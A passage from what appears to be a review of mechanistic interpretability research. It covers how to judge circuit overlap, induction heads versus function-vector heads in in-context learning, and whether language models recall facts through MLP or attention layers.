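High overlap is no more conclusive than low overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits that EAP-IG and a second method, RelP, found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Overlap alone would suggest that two different tasks share a mechanism more than two analyses of the same task do.

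Ablation showed that much of this overlap came from components that many tasks need. In one of the models, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP layers. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, this difference was 29.4 points. But those circuits varied between examples of the same task. For the typical task, neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits made up only about 4% of each circuit.

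Looking for recurring parts can tell researchers only so much. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear under different analytic settings. An edge that appears under every setting is stable, but the model may need it for every task.

The rule for breaking ties can make two circuits look more alike than they otherwise would. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logic proofs. They listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The lists had an average overlap of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When ties were broken at random, the overlap was 0.03.

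They also compared groups of connections between the two models and found an overlap of 0.16, against 0.155 for a random baseline. When they repeated the extraction on a single model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score means little without a baseline that matches the size of the circuits and the way the researchers selected them.

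### Stating what would make an explanation unique

Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim about a mechanism should disclose the assumptions that would single out its explanation. The abstract would say whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. A separate section would number the assumptions and give the evidence for each. Researchers would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what they could still conclude if the main assumptions fail.

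Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind the 2022 IOI circuit: the circuit contains every pathway for the task, patching does not activate parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The backup heads are evidence against the second assumption. The low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found cast doubt on the claim that one small circuit contains every pathway.

Lin and Liu audited how ten papers supported their causal claims. None of the papers had a section on assumptions. Five relied on a score such as faithfulness without separately stating the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate. None of the ten included a test that could have refuted its assumptions.

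In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They agreed on the type of claim in the abstract for 80% of papers (kappa 0.56), and on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% (kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu take the lower agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule could have the same effect. Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any paper, but they read only abstracts and basic publication details, which were unlikely to mention one.

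Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that these researchers can describe their results without causal language. Others may object that the new sections would become boilerplate, so Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers look for real tests instead of checking that the section exists. Disclosing assumptions would not make an explanation unique, and a stated assumption could still be false. But once a paper claims that a circuit contains every pathway, other researchers can test that claim, for instance by searching for an equally accurate circuit made of different edges.

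## In-context learning: induction heads or function-vector heads

Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow". It infers the task from the examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and have proposed two kinds of attention head as its main mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, described heads that carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models and concluded that learning from a few examples depends mainly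 on function-vector heads. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers used "in-context learning" for two different measurements.

### How researchers score the heads

Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace, and "Ada" appears again later. An induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises its logit. The head relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer, as in the IOI circuit, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head.

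To find such heads, researchers give the model N random tokens and then the same N tokens again, so that only the repetition can help it predict the second half. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the induction score as

I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to token j. The token at position i first appeared at position i − N, so position i − N + 1 holds the token that followed it. If N is 4 and the head gives the three correct tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, its score is 0.8. Yin and Steinhardt used a similar average, with N = 50 and 1,000 random sequences.

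The function-vector score takes three steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task t, such as antonyms, and average the head's output. Call this average ā(t).
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot: small, big: cold, fast:"), so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with ā(t), and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

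In symbols, the score of head a on one shuffled prompt is

P(right answer, with a's output set to ā(t)) − P(right answer),

and researchers average it over prompts and tasks. This is activation patching in the denoising direction.

Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and summed their average outputs for a task to get that task's function vector. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5% of the time across six tasks. Adding the function vector at one layer raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The function vector for antonyms also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences.

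The experiment shows that the vector is enough to trigger a task, but not that those heads are necessary for it. Todd and colleagues also noticed that the heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, though some don't behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

### The original case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the improvement shifted to match. In small models, they also ablated the heads, which removed much of the in-context learning.

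| Models | Induction heads contribute | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The ablations thus cover only small models. For large models, the evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning was correlational, and anything else that changed in the same period of training could also explain the correlation. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this and called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

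"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference shows how much the additional context helps the model predict later tokens. The paper notes that other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, doing a task from a few examples in the prompt. It uses the loss measure because that measure does not depend on a choice of tasks. Later work nevertheless often treated induction heads as the explanation of few-shot learning.

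### Ablating one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Of the 37 tasks they took from Todd and colleagues, they used 26 to calculate function-vector scores and 11 to test the effect of ablation. They added eight new tasks to the test set, for a total of 19, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt. They ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads in order of score, replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks, and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads.

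Few heads were both induction heads and function-vector heads. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score shared no heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. This is weak evidence for the smallest models, because 2% of their heads is only one to three heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5% to 15% is one to three heads.

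The scores were still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Ablating the top 10% by induction score would therefore also remove many of the strongest function-vector heads. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa.

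When the ablations included heads that scored highly on both measures, ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads, though ablating induction heads still did more damage than ablating random ones. When the ablations excluded those shared heads, most of the induction heads' effect disappeared, while ablating function-vector heads remained very damaging. Most of the induction heads' apparent contribution therefore came from the shared heads.

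The results depended on model size and on how the researchers measured in-context learning. The table shows the results with exclusion.

| Model size | Few-shot accuracy | Gain in loss from the 50th to the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | At 70 million parameters, the two kinds have similar effects | Neither kind matters clearly more than random heads |
| 345 million and above | Function-vector heads matter more, and the gap widens with size | Induction heads matter more, but the gap narrows with size |
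| Above 1 billion | Ablating induction heads does about as much damage as ablating random heads | Same pattern |

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies reached a different conclusion. Those studies used a different measure of in-context learning, did not separate the correlated heads, and often examined small models. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason, and they tested it by repeating the ablations and measuring the gain in loss on 10,000 texts. They tested the second reason with the exclusion rule and the third with the range of model sizes.

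The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Their score measures a head's effect on the right answer in few-shot prompts, which is nearly what the ablations measure, while the induction score records only where a head attends in random text. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing prevents the researchers from selecting heads that help only with the test tasks, but it doesn't remove this difference. The experiment is good evidence that copying random tokens is a poor guide to which heads matter for few-shot learning, but weaker evidence about how those heads work.

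Ablating a group of heads can also have little effect when subsets of the group have larger, opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked in three Pythia models for heads that respond to the answers given in the examples. Some of these heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. On one task in the 410-million-parameter model, ablating the supporters lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Ablating the suppressors raised it by 0.29, and ablating both left it unchanged. Setting the suppressors to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Nobody has shown that induction heads divide in this way, but the near-zero effect of ablating them as a group doesn't rule it out.

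### Why the two measures disagree

An invented example shows how a head can matter a great deal for prediction without affecting the measure Olsson and colleagues used.

| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads ablated | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads ablated | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

Here, ablating function-vector heads hurts prediction at both positions more than ablating induction heads does. But the damage is the same at both positions, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, and the measure detects only damage that grows with the amount of context.

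Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found roughly this pattern in real models. They repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with exclusion on three models in the 3-billion-parameter class, all trained on the same text. The models were an ordinary transformer, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and one that passed its input through one block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads reduced the gain in loss more.

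Kapl and colleagues also ablated 9% of the heads and measured the damage token by token. The damage from losing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Function-vector heads still mattered more late in the text in the ordinary model, but induction heads eventually mattered more in the other two models. The effect on the gain in loss is therefore not a reliable guide to which heads matter more for predicting late tokens.

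The replication also limits how far the few-shot result generalises. When the researchers ablated larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The models were similar in size and trained on the same data, so how a model acquires its layers can change how much it relies on each kind of head.

### How the heads change during training

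Yin and Steinhardt traced attention heads' induction and function-vector scores through eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse, since the heads that finished as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

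Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, and the function-vector mechanism replaces it because it works better. This fits the order in which the heads appear, but it doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less. But ablating them harms performance a lot, which Yin and Steinhardt see as a significant problem for the second explanation.

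Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads appeared. Induction heads may therefore support few-shot learning early in training, even if the finished model barely depends on them. Ablating them at an early checkpoint, or preventing them from forming, would test this. Yin and Steinhardt propose, as future work, removing them during training.

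The evidence for the change of role comes from a single model family and only eight checkpoints, although 154 are available for each Pythia run. Kapl and colleagues confirmed in their own models that function-vector heads emerge later. They also found that ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong induction heads in the original four-layer network.

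### Finer kinds of induction

The standard induction score uses random tokens, so it can miss heads that copy something more abstract. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. For example, a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They copied a head's activity from the point just before the word was due to be repeated, and checked whether this made the model more likely to produce the second piece, "ax". A head that passes on only the next token, "w", would not have this effect. They named the heads that did "concept induction heads" and found little overlap between these and the heads that copy single tokens.

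In Llama 2 7B, ablating the concept heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text. Ablating the token heads instead left it unable to copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Results for two other models were similar, but the effect of ablating token heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

A score based on random tokens mostly finds token induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show only that those heads matter little for few-shot tasks in larger models. They do not show the same for concept heads, which Feucht and colleagues found to be essential for tasks such as translation. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head, so the two groups overlap.

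Concept heads and function-vector heads have different effects on translation. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activity of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they copied function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model still translated the original word, but into English instead of Russian. In these experiments, the concept heads carried the word's meaning and the function-vector heads carried the output language. A model needs both to translate correctly, so neither kind of head alone drives the task.

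Token induction heads remain essential when the task is to learn which token follows which. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. When all induction heads were set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion either did only slightly better than chance or was at least severely impaired. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

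In classification, a model has to recognise the possible labels and choose the right one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) scored heads separately for these two jobs. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in roughly the top 20% for recognising the set of labels, but only in the top 50% for choosing between them, about the same as random heads. Induction heads may therefore help a model to answer "positive" or "negative" rather than some other word, without helping it to choose between the two. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction and function-vector scores were correlated but that the two sets of heads overlapped very little, although the paper says its result echoes a strong overlap in their findings.

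Some function-vector heads may perform a more abstract form of induction. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. They identified heads they called symbolic induction heads, which predict whether role A or B comes next, and heads in later layers that retrieve the token filling that role. They found that symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads.

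*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads, and tests the connection in Gemma 2 2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With the symbolic induction heads also ablated, accuracy was 65% on ABA and still 89% on ABB. The vector could therefore replace the output of those heads fully for ABB and partly for ABA. This supports the idea that function vectors carry the result of symbolic induction, at least for such patterns.

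The heads behind in-context learning aren't function-vector heads in every task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, where the sum in every example is one too high, and located heads that add the extra 1. These heads work much like induction heads, but with a function in place of a token, and none of them were function-vector heads.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a circuit that fits neither of the original categories well. They tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty heads in the middle layers record, at each label, the class of the sentence before it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers, called readers, attend to the labels whose recorded class matches the new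 sentence and copy them. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

They tested this by replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class while keeping its label. This shifted the log-probability margin between the two labels by 2.87 towards the wrong one. They reproduced 2.35 of that shift by copying over only the part of the label tokens' activity that the later heads match against. The shift depended on the class rather than the wording, since a different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08.

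No single head contributed more than 0.2 to the log-probability of the answer, so the behaviour depends on many heads acting together. This is a problem for methods that compare short lists of top heads. Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, has 1,152 heads, so the top 2% is 23 heads. At that cutoff, ablation with exclusion could exclude at most a quarter of the reader heads and would count the rest as a different kind of head.

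## Factual recall: MLP layers or attention layers

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", it recalls a fact it learned in training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced such facts mainly to MLP layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for GPT and Llama models but reported that Qwen models depend more on early attention layers. Work from 2026 suggests that Qwen models use early attention more than Llama models do, but that both still recall facts mainly through MLP layers.

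### Causal tracing on one prompt

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching in the denoising direction. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for the Space Needle prompt, whose subject consists of the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
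2. Run it again, adding random noise to the vectors of the four subject tokens. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but set one component's output at one token back to its saved value. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the new probability.

The component's indirect effect is

P(Seattle, noisy run with the component restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run).

Researchers often divide the indirect effect by the probability lost to the noise, here 0.922. If restoring some MLP layers raised the probability to 0.462, their indirect effect would be 0.461, or half of the loss. Repeating step 3 for every layer and token shows where restoring clean information raises the probability most.

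Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer hardly helped, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token ("le" in the example), restoring MLP layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention layers raised it by up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

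In a second test, called severing, they restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then no longer helped, so its earlier effect must have come through the MLP layers above. Restoring it at higher layers still helped. They saw no such change when they severed attention instead.

They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in the subject's name and output remembered facts about it, which later attention layers copy to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k (the subject) into a value Wk (facts about the subject). To make the model answer "Paris", ROME first searches for a value v that produces this answer, then changes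 W so that k leads to v. In the simplest case, where the stored keys are uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions, the new matrix is

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying the edited weight matrix by k gives v, while any key at right angles to k still gives its old value. On one benchmark, ROME changed the answer successfully 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning a single layer achieved 99.6%, so success on the edited prompt alone is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. ROME's advantage was that its edits also carried over to paraphrases and left other facts unchanged.

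In the 2022 paper, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, an early hint of the later dispute. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention might store some facts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, or that these models, because they have fewer layers, might have to gather the words of the subject's name within one or two layers.

### Finding a fact and changing it

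If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

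Across nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects failed edits at the last layer. Such high success also leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held for other measures of success and for less reliable editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all methods and variants, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of variation beyond what the layer explained. Tracing helped most when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is the variant most similar to tracing itself.

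Storing, recalling and overwriting a fact are different, so an edit can change a model's answer at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose a model is asked where the Space Needle is, the weights of layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and nothing else affects the answer. The fact is stored in those three layers, and tracing finds it there because it measures which activations carry the answer when the model recalls the fact. An edit that makes layer 12 add 10 points to "Paris" still changes the answer, because "Seattle" has only 6 points, even though layer 12 held nothing about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

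*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer is the best to edit for most facts. This fits the finding that edit success depends more on which layer is edited than on where tracing locates the fact.

Redundancy may also contribute. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. To skip a layer, they gave it activations from a prompt about another subject. Across 2,000 facts per model, the set averaged about five layers in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. In more than 80% of cases, a second, usually deeper set also worked. Hochman et al. suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. It is unclear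 whether the models use the deeper sets when nobody intervenes.

Tracing correctly picked out the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, so Hase and colleagues did not conclude that tracing is useless. But their result means that a successful edit to an MLP layer is weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

### Several mechanisms that add up

Attention has a clearer role after the model has looked up facts about the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J into three steps:

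1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to its last token.
2. Information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the right fact from the subject.

For the first step, they took the 50 words most strongly represented at the subject's last token and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, setting ten early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. For the third step, they checked which layers' outputs at the end of the prompt favoured the model's answer over every other word. At least one attention layer did so for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did for 31.3%.

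Some of these heads seem to store facts as well as copy information, even in the GPT models on which the MLP account was based. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the final steps more closely, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They measured how much each component directly added to the logit of each possible answer. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four sources of support for "Italy":

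- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Rome and Italy.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers also promote many countries.

No single source has to find the answer alone. The numbers below are invented to show how two of them could do so together.

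| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The subject heads alone would produce "Rome" and the relation heads alone would produce "Spain", but adding their outputs produces "Italy". Subject heads are also active when their information is irrelevant. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

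The choice of metric can hide the contribution of relation heads. If researchers measured only the difference between the logits for "Italy" and "Spain", a relation head that raises both equally would appear to have no effect. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, whose metric compares two names and so leaves out how the model predicts that a name should come next.

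These findings add later steps to Meng and colleagues' account without contradicting its claim about the subject's last token. The work on Qwen, however, challenges that claim.

### GPT and Llama compared with Qwen

Choe and colleagues studied 17 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters: five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four distilled DeepSeek models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models further on the output of its R1 model. For each of the 17 models, the researchers took 100 facts that it recalled correctly and intervened at the subject's last token in three ways.

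The first experiments used restoration, as in causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early MLP layers had large effects. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers stood out, and the effect was concentrated in a single layer.

Next, they severed the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

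| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

MLP layers matter far more than attention layers by this test in all four models, and the Qwen results closely resemble the Llama ones. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the importance of attention because information can bypass a blocked layer.

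They therefore relied more on the third experiment, knockout, which sets the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. They measured what share of the model's top 50 output words were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, the share fell sharply when they knocked out early MLP layers. In the two Qwen-based models, it also fell sharply when they knocked out early attention layers.

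The pattern had exceptions in the other models. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, for example, and the DeepSeek model based on Qwen 7B gave inconsistent results. The paper's appendix describes attention and MLP layers as contributing jointly in the restoration experiment for the Qwen family as a whole, a weaker claim than the one in its abstract.

### How much of the difference comes from the method

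The conflicting results for Qwen make sense if attention and MLP layers work in sequence. Early attention may only pass the subject's name to its last token, where MLP layers then turn the name into "Seattle". In that case, restoring attention in a noisy run would recover the answer because the MLP layers would again receive a clean name. Knocking attention out would remove the name and so the answer. But if researchers restore the residual stream after the name has arrived, severing attention should change little, while severing the MLP layers should remove most of the effect. Choe and colleagues found this combination in Qwen. If early attention supplied the finished answer, severing the MLP layers should probably have removed less of the effect.

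One of their controls seems to count against this reading but doesn't rule it out. They repeated the restoration experiment with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, so attention had no separate pieces of a name to gather, and early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models. But an attention head can also attend to the token at its own position, so its restored output could still supply a clean copy of a single-token subject.

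*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly, though in a different kind of model. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. When the researchers restored one layer at a time, the first attention layer had an effect of about 0.23, and no single MLP layer exceeded about 0.03. When they restored groups of layers, the MLP groups had a larger effect than the attention groups.

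| Restored in LLaDA-8B | Effect |
|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.238 |
| MLP layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Both | 0.943 |

The number of layers restored at once can therefore affect whether attention or MLP layers seem more important. Restoring a single layer can reveal the effect of an attention layer that acts in one step, but a lookup spread over eight MLP layers becomes visible only when researchers restore them together. This may explain part of the Qwen result. Choe and colleagues describe restoring a module "at a specific layer", and if they restored layers one at a time, the comparison would have favoured attention.

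Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, restored ten layers at a time in four models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Early MLP layers at the subject's last token were the main site in all four. Early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model whose training started from Qwen's weights. A gradient-based method and MLP layer knockouts also supported the main site. The results therefore confirm that early attention is unusually important in Qwen but contradict the claim that it matters more than the MLP layers.

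Other recent work is consistent with this, though none of it repeats the comparison.

- *Moir* (2026) reports strong tracing effects for MLP layers in Qwen3 8B, especially layers 8 to 17, but did not use the same test to compare them with attention.
- *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found that severing MLP layers did more damage than severing attention in Gemma 2 2B, with the largest gap at layers 3 to 10. Since severing also favours MLP layers in Qwen, this doesn't show that Gemma and Qwen differ.
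- *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching and found both early MLP and early attention layers active at the subject's tokens in every language model it tested. Early attention is therefore not unique to Qwen.
- *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that ablating MLP layers affected factual words more than ablating attention, and that ablating both did not increase the effect. This is what one would expect if the two work in sequence, since breaking either step is enough to stop recall.

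Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLP layers. Park and Jo edited MLP layers in Dream, a model derived from Qwen, and got the new answer 93% to 95% of the time, so following the recommendation isn't necessary for editing Dream. By Hase and colleagues' argument, however, this success doesn't show where Dream stored the original facts.

### What could make Qwen different

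Park and Jo used the same procedure on Llama and Qwen, so the extra contribution from attention in Qwen is probably a real difference between the models. This difference also seems to persist through further training. Choe and colleagues found that distilled models generally resembled the models they started from, and Dream resembles Qwen although it generates text differently. The cause is therefore more likely to be Qwen's architecture or original training than anything DeepSeek did.

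Choe and colleagues compared several architectural properties but could not identify a cause.

| Model | Main site, according to Choe and colleagues | Layers | MLP width | Attention heads in total | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLP | 48 | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Early MLP | 16 | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early MLP | 32 | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 |
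| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Early attention | 28 | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Early attention | 48 | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 |

The width of the MLP layers doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B has wider layers than either Qwen model. The number of heads doesn't either, since one Qwen model has the fewest and the other has the most. Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, so the type of attention can't explain the difference. The 48-layer Qwen model shows the pattern and the 16-layer Llama model does not, which contradicts Meng and colleagues' suggestion that models with fewer layers depend more on early attention.

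Vocabulary size is the only property in the table that separates the two groups. Choe and colleagues doubt that it is enough to explain the difference, because Llama's vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's, yet Llama behaves like GPT-2. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of vocabulary size, because all the Qwen models come from one developer and probably share much of their training data and methods. Anything they have in common would separate the groups equally well. To find the cause, researchers would need to train models that differ in only one of these properties.

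## Comparing circuits across checkpoints, random seeds and model sizes

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines finding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M attach adjectives to their nouns, and asks what this would imply about other models. There is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this job if someone retrains the model from a new seed, because a head's number within its layer is only a label. Reordering the heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small have about 479 million equivalent orders. Layer numbers mean more, because layers run in sequence.

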